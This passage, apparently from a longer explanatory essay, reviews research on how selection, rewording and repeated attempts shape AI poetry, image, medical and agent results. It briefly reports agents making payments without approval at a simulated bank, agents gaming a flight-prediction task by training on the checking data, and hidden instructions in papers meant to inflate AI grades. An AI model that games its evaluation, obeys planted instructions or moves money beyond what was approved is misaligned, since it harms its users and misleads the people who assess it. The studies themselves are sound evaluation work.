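The preference experiment also tested the effect of disclosing authorship. Half the judges knew which poem in each pair came from GPT-2, and they chose the human poem 6.44 times out of ten, against 6.54 for those who didn't know. Köbis and Mossink did not test whether knowing about the selection would have changed the judges' opinion of GPT-2.

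### ChatGPT poems without selection

Porter and Machery (2024) got a very different result with a newer model. Their *Scientific Reports* paper, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used five poems by each of ten well-known poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style, without giving it feedback or further instructions, and kept the first five it produced per poet. Each of 1,634 participants read five poems by one poet and the five imitations, in random order, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each.

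The participants were right 46.6% of the time. With 16,340 judgments, that is too far below 50% to be chance, so they must have shared mistaken ideas about what AI poetry looks like. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on a seven-point scale, and scored the AI poems about one point higher for overall quality than the human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that people with little experience of poetry like poems they can easily understand and expect AI poems to be worse, so when they like a poem, they take this as a sign that a person wrote it.

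In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the word "indistinguishable" and shows that a simple rule separates the two sets well. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It is right for about 88% of the poems in each set, and it was right for 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology. Davis expects readers would score very high if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind, but he didn't test this. The failure to tell the poems apart is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote like the poets, and better evidence that the participants didn't know what to look for.

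Davis's review also shows what an unfiltered set of poems can contain. One of the fifty "AI" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Another took its entire first stanza from Emily Dickinson. Someone choosing poems to show off ChatGPT would probably have discarded both if they had recognised them. The experiment marked participants wrong for attributing the Chaucer lines to a human poet, even though a human poet wrote them. But that poem accounts for only about 1% of the judgments, so it cannot explain the overall result.

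More recent experiments have also found that readers are poor at telling unselected AI poems from human ones. For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers developed an AI poet in a workshop, then had it write 30 poems from one basic prompt. Fifty students and graduates, most of them in the humanities, each judged three of its poems and three by established poets, all drawn at random. They labelled the human poems as human 54% of the time and the AI poems as human 52% of the time. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with more than ten years' schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged the same 600 poems from a large collection of human and AI verse. Their scores ranged from 47% to 54%.

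| Experiment | AI poems | How the researchers took them | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink, first experiment | Smaller GPT-2, against untrained writers | Chosen | 50.2% |
| Köbis and Mossink, second experiment | Full GPT-2, against professionals | Chosen | 53.7% |
| Köbis and Mossink, second experiment | Full GPT-2, against professionals | At random | 65.5% |
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT 3.5, against famous poets | First five | 46.6% |
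| *Creating a digital poet* | AI poet developed in a workshop | At random | 51.0% |
| *Who Wrote This Line?* | Classical Chinese verse | At random from a collection | 51.3% |

### Does selection matter less as models improve?

Readers recognized random GPT-2 poems as machine-written about two times in three, but people could prevent this by choosing which poems to show. ChatGPT 3.5's poems passed as human-written without selection. If most of a model's poems already pass, selection can add little to the pass rate, just as retrying adds little on an easy programming problem.

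The strongest support for the idea that better models need less selection comes from *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), which used the same test for two models. Readers trying to tell human haiku from AI ones were right 67% of the time when the AI haiku came from LLaMA-2, released by Meta in 2023, and close to chance when they came from OpenAI's much newer GPT-5. However, the experiment did not compare picked poems with random ones. A model's release date is also a poor guide, since poems from ChatGPT 3.5, which is slightly older than LLaMA-2, fooled readers completely. The kind of poem and the human poems used for comparison must matter too.

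Comparing Köbis and Mossink with Porter and Machery has the same problem on a larger scale, because almost everything differed between the two experiments. In the first, GPT-2 could only continue a text, so it started from a professional's opening lines. In the second, ChatGPT could follow an instruction to imitate a named poet and wrote its poems from the beginning. Neither experiment measured how much rewording the prompt might have improved the poems.

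The human poems also differed. Davis notes that many of the poems in Porter and Machery's set are difficult, and suggests that readers might have liked more popular poets, such as Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost, better. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English. If readers mistook obscurity for a machine's nonsense, the choice of human poems helped ChatGPT. This is also a form of selection, though the researchers did not pick the poets for this purpose.

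The judges' task also differed. Köbis and Mossink's judges compared two poems, knowing that a human had written exactly one of them, while Porter and Machery's participants judged each poem by itself, which is harder. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, someone who picks the right poem from a pair 65.5% of the time would be right about single poems 61% of the time. The difference in task therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between 65.5% and 46.6%.

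A direct test would be to generate, say, twenty poems per prompt with an old model and a new one. Some readers would get a random poem from each batch, others would get the one a person had picked, and both groups would get the same human poems for comparison. Porter and Machery had no group that read picked poems, so their result shows that ChatGPT's poems could do well without selection, but not what selection would have added.

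Selection might also have added little because ChatGPT's poems were very alike. Davis found that all five imitations of T. S. Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape", and that nearly all the poems in the set use the same few rhyme schemes. A person choosing among five similar poems has less to gain than one choosing among five GPT-2 poems, some of which may be close to gibberish. Selection can matter less when a model's poems are better on average, or when they are merely more uniform.

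Once readers can only guess whether a person or an AI wrote a poem, a better poem can't make them much worse at telling, but they may still like it more. In a haiku experiment by Hitsuwari and colleagues, summarised in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, participants could not tell human haiku from AI ones, yet they rated AI haiku made with human intervention the most beautiful. Intervention can mean more than choosing among poems, so the result does not isolate the effect of selection. But it suggests that people can keep improving the poems they show even after readers can no longer tell who or what wrote them.

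How much selection improves the poems depends on whose taste counts. Porter and Machery's participants liked the plain, rhyming poems that Davis calls banal. If Davis picked the best of twenty ChatGPT poems, he would presumably look for an original phrase or an unusual form, and those participants might like his choice less than a random one. A user with ordinary taste could be better at picking what other people will like.

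## An experiment that separated the model's contribution from the rewording

The poetry experiments measured the effect of selection but not of rewording. When a reworded prompt gets a better answer, the cause may be the new words, chance, or a newer model that would have done as well with the old prompt. One large experiment with image generators separated these causes. For text, the evidence comes from researchers who asked chatbots the same questions many times in different words, and from a medical study that compared chatbots alone with chatbots used by members of the public.

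### Copying a picture in ten attempts

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment in which people tried to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each of 1,893 Americans saw one of 15 target pictures, such as a woman in a surgical mask holding a red shopping basket. They had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts, and each new image appeared next to the target. The generator had no memory of earlier prompts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Everyone earned $4, and people whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8.

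The researchers randomly gave each person one of three OpenAI image generators, without saying which: DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting each prompt first, as it usually does.

To score an image, a program called CLIP converted it and the target into two lists of numbers, a and b, that reflect what each picture shows. The score was the cosine similarity of the lists,

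a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when they differ.

Jahani and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and averaged the scores, so a participant gained nothing in the analysis from one lucky image. They also counted all of each person's first ten prompts, apart from a few with technical problems, so nobody could raise the average by hiding failures. The result estimates what a typical single attempt with each prompt would produce, with luck and selection largely excluded.

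### Running old prompts on the new model

People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The higher scores could therefore come from the better model, the fuller prompts or both. To find out, Jahani and colleagues replayed the prompts in four combinations:

1. They ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2 again, which gave the starting point.
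2. They ran the same prompts on DALL-E 3. The wording stayed fixed, so any improvement came from the model.
3. They ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Compared with step 2 the model stayed fixed, so any further improvement came from the prompts.
4. They ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, to see whether these prompts were better in general or only suited the newer model.

They generated all four sets of images in the same period of 2024, in case OpenAI had changed the models since the experiment.

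| Gain in similarity over the starting point | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The new model alone accounted for 0.0084 of the total gain, or 51%, and the adapted prompts added 0.0079, or 48% (the percentages don't sum to 100 because of rounding). On the old model, the new prompts added only 0.0020, which could easily be chance, so a long, precise description seems to help only if the model can follow it.

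### Half of the improvement, not half of the quality

The 48% is a share of the difference between two models, not of an image's total quality, and that difference was small. Average similarity for the 15 targets ranged from 0.669 to 0.892, so 0.0079 is a tiny change, about 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random prompt by a DALL-E 3 user would score higher than a random prompt by a DALL-E 2 user only about 53% of the time when both ran on DALL-E 3.

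The prompts' share of the gain also depends on the order of the steps. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first and the prompts second, which gives the prompts 48%. If they had changed the prompts first, the prompts' share would have been 0.0020, or 12% of the gain. Both calculations are correct, because most of the prompts' contribution appears only in combination with the new model. The 48% is how much of an upgrade's benefit people would lose if they kept writing prompts in the old way.

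The figure is also imprecise. The published significance level implies a 95% confidence interval for the prompts' contribution of about 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. Changing the measure of similarity affects the estimate much less. The prompts' share was 45% with DreamSim, which is designed to match human perception more closely, and 56% with CLIP scores standardised for each picture and attempt.

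The most important detail for the question of undisclosed retries is that both groups reworded their prompts. The replay compares rewording with feedback from the new model against rewording with feedback from the old one. It does not compare people who reworded with people who sent only one prompt. The closest comparison is the change from the first attempt to the tenth.

### From the first attempt to the tenth

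Average similarity rose by about 0.0011 per attempt for DALL-E 2 users and 0.0021 for DALL-E 3 users. Over the nine steps from the first prompt to the tenth, the total gains were 0.010 and 0.019, or 0.12 and 0.23 standard deviations. Nine rounds of rewording with DALL-E 3 therefore raised similarity by slightly more than that model's average advantage over DALL-E 2. The analysis followed the same people throughout, so weaker participants giving up cannot explain the rise.

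Scores rose overall but fell at the second attempt in both groups, because many people referred back to their first prompt despite instructions that the generator would not retain it. Such a follow-up might have worked in an ordinary chat, where the model receives the earlier messages.

The trend also raises a doubt about the 48%. Nobody had seen an image from their generator when they wrote their first prompt, so adaptation cannot explain a difference at that point. But the fitted trend puts DALL-E 3 users ahead by 0.013 at the first attempt, more than the model's effect of 0.0084 in the replay. This discrepancy is within the margin of error, but the DALL-E 3 group may have included people who were slightly better at describing images, in which case the true effect of adaptation is smaller.

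Choosing the best image probably helps much more than learning to write better prompts. If one person's ten images varied half as much as all participants' images of the same target, then by the bell-curve figures given earlier, the best of the ten would be about 0.77 standard deviations above that person's average. That is over three times the 0.23 that DALL-E 3 users gained by rewording. A user who posts the best of ten images benefits from both selection and rewording, but readers can reproduce only the part that comes from the final prompt, and only if the user publishes that prompt.

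Jahani and colleagues also compared each person's first prompt with their best one and treated the improvement as evidence of learning. This evidence is weak, because the best of ten prompts will usually beat the first even if the person learns nothing. The trend across attempts is better evidence.

Participants also mistook luck for skill. The researchers had many images for each prompt, so they could tell whether the one a participant saw was better or worse than that prompt usually produced. After a lucky image, people kept more of the prompt and wrote a longer one next. They had no way of knowing that their wording had contributed little to the image's quality. Even so, their next prompts scored somewhat higher than those of people who had just seen an unlucky image, perhaps because people in the unlucky group abandoned descriptions that were working.

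Practice with AI did not seem to help, as people who often used generative AI tended to score lower than others. So did people who often programmed. Higher scorers wrote longer prompts and reused more of each prompt in the next one, but these habits may not have caused the higher scores.

### When the system rewrites the prompt

In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail, without telling the user. These participants beat the DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069, so the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 had not seen the target picture, so the details it added were often wrong for someone who wanted an exact copy.

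A language model given the target image did much better. Jahani and colleagues had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write prompts for each picture. On the easiest target, images from its prompts averaged 0.944, compared with 0.892 for images from the participants' prompts. So machine rewriting need not do harm if the model is given the goal.

The researchers could not switch the rewriting off completely for the second group either. They added a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged, but GPT-4 still changed 59% of them, although less heavily. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical text, the prompts sent to the image model averaged 77 when compared with what people had typed, against 44 in the group with full rewriting. The DALL-E 3 results therefore include some rewriting, and a model that received the exact words might have done better still.

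Silent rewriting, like internal attempts, happens again for the next user of the same product. But a person who copies a posted prompt into another product may get a quite different result, because the original image model received a longer prompt that nobody saw.

### A task without a fixed target

The final version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, published in April 2026, added a second experiment from the summer of 2025. In it, 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary organisations, such as a Vermont family brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. The generators and the replay method were the same. Because there was no target to copy, a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of logos and picked the one that better met the brief. The researchers used its nearly 21 million comparisons to calculate a strength score for each logo.

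DALL-E 3 users did better by 0.57 standard deviations, a much larger advantage than in the copying task. The model accounted for 93% of this advantage and the adapted prompts for 7%. The 7% was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its confidence interval goes up to only about 16%. Silent rewriting did no harm here, as it raised the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 3%, well within the margin of error.

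People again adapted to DALL-E 3 by writing prompts about 25% longer, but this hardly improved the logos. A person who wants one particular result has to describe it to the model, so a better description gets closer to it. When many results would do, the model can fill in the gaps itself. If someone rewords a logo prompt ten times and shows the best version, the rewording probably contributed little to the result.

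This experiment used only one image per prompt, so luck would make the score for any single prompt unreliable, but it mostly cancels out in averages over thousands of prompts. The judge was an AI model, whose taste in logos may differ from a customer's.

Both experiments tested a single upgrade between two image generators that are now old, with people who had under half an hour to learn. Neither tested a chatbot that writes text or one that remembers the conversation. The replay method would work for either, but the percentages may differ.

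### Please, or I order you

For text, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested popular prompting advice in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

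The choice between these two openings could greatly change the success rate on a single question. For GPT-4o, one question had a success rate 61 percentage points higher with one opening, and another had a rate 63 points higher with the other. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs per opening, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 20 points among 198 questions.

The polite opening helped on some questions and hurt on others, for no reason anyone could identify, and across all the questions these differences nearly cancelled out. The researchers compared the two openings by the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. Only one of the six comparisons (three for each model) showed a clear difference, which favoured the polite opening with GPT-4o mini.

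Rewording a prompt can therefore work better than resending it, even when neither wording is better in general. Suppose one wording succeeds 20% of the time on some question and another 80%, and the user doesn't know which is better. A user who picks one wording at random and sends it twice has a 66% chance of at least one correct answer. A user who sends each wording once has an 84% chance. The user still needs to recognise the correct answer, and may then wrongly recommend the successful wording to others as a trick that works.

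Meincke and colleagues did find a consistent effect when they removed an instruction to give the answer in a fixed format. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by about 9 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12. But the share that each model answered correctly in most runs hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without helping the models solve more questions.

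Later reports from the same group reached similar conclusions about other techniques. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises a test of offering to tip models or threatening them. Neither significantly improved overall results, although performance on individual questions again changed dramatically and unpredictably. Asking models to think step by step modestly improved the average performance of those that do not normally reason before answering, but also made their answers more variable. Models that already reason gained little and took 20% to 80% longer.

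The fourth report tested whether telling a chatbot that it is an expert improves its answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, this brought no consistent gain in six models on about 500 hard questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. Telling the model to answer like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six. Some models refused to answer when their assigned expertise didn't match the question, in some cases more than 10 times out of 25.

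All these tests used questions with known answers and complete information. They provide little evidence about style, for which Meincke still considers expert roles useful. They also don't cover the most obvious reason to reword a prompt, which is that the first version omitted something the model needed.

### What patients leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured what happens when people have to decide for themselves what to tell a chatbot. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. In autumn 2024, 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in these situations. They had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o,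 Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), with as many messages as they liked. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model, and counted every answer. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group named relevant conditions significantly more often than the people using the models, and chose the right action about as often.

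In the conversations, where participants described the problem themselves, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. So roughly 26 points of the 60-point drop occurred because the model received a worse description or responded to it badly. The rest of the drop occurred between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Unlike adding "please", this kind of rewording can help by giving the model new facts. But participants often did not know which facts mattered, and in two conversations the chatbot added wrong suggestions to an initially correct answer after the participant gave more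 detail.

Participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

In one case, two people sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as sensitivity to small changes in wording. It could equally be the random variation that occurs with identical prompts, since each person received only one reply. Running both messages many times would help distinguish these explanations.

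A demonstration can mislead even without hidden retries. Someone can paste a doctor's complete description into a chatbot and honestly post the correct first answer, which is typical for that prompt. But a patient who has to write the description is much less likely to get the correct answer. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for the participants, because another language model playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

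The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether users would benefit as much. A chatbot could make up for an incomplete first message by asking good questions, as doctors do.

### Wording sensitivity in newer models

Older models could be very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a test in which a Llama 2 model from 2023 scored 9% with the worst prompt and 45 percentage points higher with the best. In another test, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, rephrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest.

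Some of this sensitivity has declined. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Meincke as saying that people expected a lot from expert roles when language models first appeared, but "it matters less today". Step-by-step instructions add little now that many models reason without them. The Wharton group also ran about 40,000 trials in which AI models graded papers containing hidden instructions meant to raise the grade. The instructions raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 points on average but barely affected most newer models, though Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Resisting a hidden instruction is different from giving the same answer to two ordinary wordings of a question, but both require the model to ignore words that should not matter.

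Rewording prompts still had large effects on small models in measurements from 2026. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how often three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, failed on questions when the prompt put pressure on them. With twelve new versions of the pressure, the models' failure rates were 13 to 29 percentage points lower, on average, than with the original script. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested whether models go along with an answer that the prompt endorses. In Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer 70.8% of the time with one wording and 4.2% with a paraphrase.

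Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave, and there is little evidence about them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, concludes that the models are still sensitive to prompting, but in different ways. Users of GPT-3 had to choose and order their examples carefully. Later models can do without examples but may respond differently when the requested format, the order of messages or the available tools change.

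Some decline in the effect of wording is almost inevitable on any fixed set of questions once models answer nearly all of them correctly with any reasonable prompt. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), based on 132,000 prompt variations, reports a systematic link between a prompt's average performance and its stability. On harder tasks, where the same model succeeds only half the time, wording may matter as much as it once did on easy ones. The popular formulas have lost much of their value, but a user with a hard question may still get different answers depending on how they phrase it.

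*When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from the same data, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Some models gave almost identical lists whenever they received the same prompt, but very different lists for the two prompts. So a reader who tests a "one prompt" claim by resending the published prompt can rule out a lucky draw, but can't tell whether the prompt was reworded many times before it worked. To check for that, the reader would also need to ask the question in their own words.

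## One run against many runs in tests of AI agents

Researchers sometimes give a model many attempts at each task in a test, much as a reader might resend a published prompt ten times. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 with Codex, an OpenAI programming model. With one answer per problem, the basic version of Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems. With 100 answers per problem, it wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 70.2% of them. Someone who showed only the passing programs could have made a model that usually failed on its first attempt look like it usually succeeded.

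Researchers now make the same comparison with agents. An agent's attempt can take an hour and cost several dollars, so its user has more reason to accept the first result than someone asking a chatbot for a poem. In several studies from 2026, researchers ran agents enough times to measure what a user misses by stopping after one attempt.

### Planning DNA experiments

Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Cloning*, gave eight agents 50 tasks from the notebooks of molecular biologists. Each task specified a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) to build and listed the materials in stock. The agent wrote a laboratory protocol, which a simulator carried out. An attempt passed only if it ended with a single product with exactly the right sequence. Every agent attempted every task ten times. The three that did best on single attempts were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's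 Claude Opus 5.5.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | Tasks passed all ten times | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 2 of 50 | $2.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 44.6% | 58.0% | 3 of 50 | $4.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 48.3% | 66.0% | 0 of 50 | $0.46 |

Opus did better than Sol on single attempts, but by the fifth attempt Sol had solved more tasks at least once. Opus passed 95 of its 500 attempts, covering 29 tasks, while Sol's 82 passes covered 33. With only 50 tasks, the two agents' confidence intervals overlap widely at both one attempt and ten, so the reversal might not appear with another set of tasks. The difference in cost is much clearer, since ten attempts by Sol cost $4.60, slightly less than one by Opus. For about the same money, a laboratory could get at least one working protocol for 66% of the tasks with Sol, compared with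 19% with Opus.

But the laboratory would have to know which of the ten protocols worked. Sivakumar and colleagues report that a failed protocol typically reads like a complete and well-reasoned plan. In two-thirds of Astra's failures, the first fatal error concerned the primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to be copied. For example, two primers might each look suitable but stick to each other. An experienced biologist would check for this, while a beginner might find out only after days of work. A user with the simulator can benefit from Astra's 72%, but a beginner who picks one of the ten protocols at random has a 27% chance of getting one that works.

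### Moving money at a simulated bank

*Bank-World* tested four models on 50 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. On the 25 tasks given as a single instruction, Sol passed 55% of its attempts. It passed 20 tasks at least once (a pass@8 of 80%) but only 8 tasks every time (a pass^8 of 32%).

In the other 25 tasks, a simulated employee answered the agent's questions and sometimes changed the instructions. xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 22 of these tasks at least once but none every time, while Sol passed 14 at least once and 5 every time. Their averages were fairly close, at 36.5% for Grok and 42.5% for Sol, so they show little of this difference in consistency.

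The testers started every attempt from a fresh copy of the bank, which a real customer cannot do. The researchers checked nine tasks for improper payments and found 41 attempts in which agents paid out money without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Trying again does not reverse a payment, whereas a user who dislikes a chatbot's poem can discard it and ask for another.

### What three or ten attempts add

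Agents' work can also vary in quality without clearly passing or failing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score is the chance the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing would give 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

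Six combinations of agent and model did this job 52 times each. The median score after a single run was 0.7412, an improvement of 0.0264. Compared with a single run, keeping the best of three added 0.0081 and keeping the best of ten added 0.0136, which increased the improvement by about half. The extra runs helped most by avoiding bad results. Going from one run to ten raised the 5th percentile of the scores by 0.0240 and the 95th percentile by only 0.0076.

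These numbers are small, but so are the differences between models on this task. The best of three runs with the small model GLM-5.3 Flash had a median score of 0.7473, while a single run with the larger GLM-5.3 had a median of 0.7482. Someone who reported the best of three runs without disclosing the other two could make the small model look almost equal to the large one.

Selection worked well here because the researchers had a good way to check the programs. They ranked them on 100,000 other flights with known outcomes, and this ranking almost exactly matched the one on the hidden million flights. They also excluded runs that had broken the rules, for instance by training on the flights meant for checking. Only 10 of the 312 runs had done so, but they included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a batch of ten runs would contain at least one such run about a quarter of the time, and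 anyone looking only at scores would often choose it.

### Luck in a whole test and luck in a single task

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The agent mentioned earlier, with a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, scored 37.0% on its best complete run.

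Publishing the best of ten complete runs would have raised this agent's score by 2.6 points, compared with 18.5 points for picking the best of five attempts at each task. In a complete run, good luck on some tasks mostly cancels out bad luck on others, but picking task by task keeps the lucky attempts and discards the unlucky ones. The Economist's interview with GPT-2 benefited in the same way.

An error of two or three points still matters when researchers announce improvements of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real 2-point difference between typical agents takes about nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. They say most papers use a single run and too few state the number of runs, but they did not count the papers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that comparisons based on a few runs are also unreliable on a single task. When they compared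 two agents that used the same model, averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent appeared better 28% to 44% of the time.

### Why many attempts need a verifier

A high pass@k helps only a user who can find the correct answer among the k attempts. If the user relies on an imperfect checker, the benefit depends on how often the checker accepts wrong answers.

Take a task on which each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The user keeps the first answer that the checker accepts and gives up after N attempts. From a formula in Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the chance of ending up with a right answer is

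(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. Here a is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and s is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The second part of the formula is the chance that the checker accepts anything in N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first part, a / s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. It is 0.66, and no number of attempts can raise it.

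| Chance of ending with a right answer | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% task, perfect checker | 0.30 | 0.83 | over 0.99 | 1 |
| 30% task, imperfect checker | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 5% task, perfect checker | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 5% task, imperfect checker | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On the hard task, four out of five accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker is the same. An answer that passes only after a long series of failures therefore deserves less trust than one that passes at once, because the failures suggest that the task is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic check, they found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts. This does not apply if the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

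*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of the gain from repeated attempts can be lost without a reliable way to pick out the right answer. A small Llama 3 model answered 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 answers per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Without the answer key, the usual ways of choosing an answer, by majority vote or by a second model's scores, got at best 40.5% of the problems right with 100 answers and 41.4% with 10,000. On programming tasks, where test suites could identify the successes, another model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

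A majority vote fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. One *Bank-World* task required the agent to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. All four models tended to subtract the fees from the credit and then charge them again. Sol did this in seven of eight attempts and Opus in five. Sol got the whole task right once and Opus twice, but a majority vote would have produced the double charge.

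Asking other chatbots for a second opinion has a similar weakness, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Still, some AI judges are much more useful than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairings of a model that solves problems with one that checks the solutions, allowing up to ten attempts. A measure calculated from a single round of checking reliably predicted how much the retries helped.

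Even automatic tests miss some errors. Chen and colleagues used an average of only 7.7 tests per problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applied a much larger set of tests to the same problems and found that many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. This happened more often with weaker models, some of which would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries checked by the original tests. Codex therefore probably did not solve some of the problems counted in its 70.2%.

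Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more harm than having no program. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free, and it was zero for a weak model when the penalty was large enough.

Many chatbot users have only their own judgment to check answers with. In the medical experiment described earlier, participants chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than at random. Five more suggestions would have helped them little, no matter how good the best one was.

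### Which measure suits which use

Pass@1 is the right measure for a casual user who asks once and cannot check the answer. It should be averaged over several runs, since a single run may be lucky. It is also the right starting point for judging a screenshot, because it estimates how likely the next person to send that prompt is to get a correct answer.

Pass@k suits tasks where results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing a program with a thorough test suite. The value of k should be the number of attempts the user is willing to make. A pass@100 score is a poor guide for someone who will give up after three.

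Safety testers also need pass@k, because they want to know what a model can do at its best. A criminal using an agent to break into a computer needs to succeed only once, and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, pass@1 makes the danger look negligible, but 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing none.

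*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) argues that pass^k is the appropriate measure for agents that work unattended and that pass@k is dangerously misleading. It gives the example of an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%, which it describes as the result of empirical testing. The formulas give the same values for an agent with a 70% chance of success on every task. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the figures look more like a worked example than a measurement. The argument is still sound, because nobody is there to discard an unattended agent's failures.

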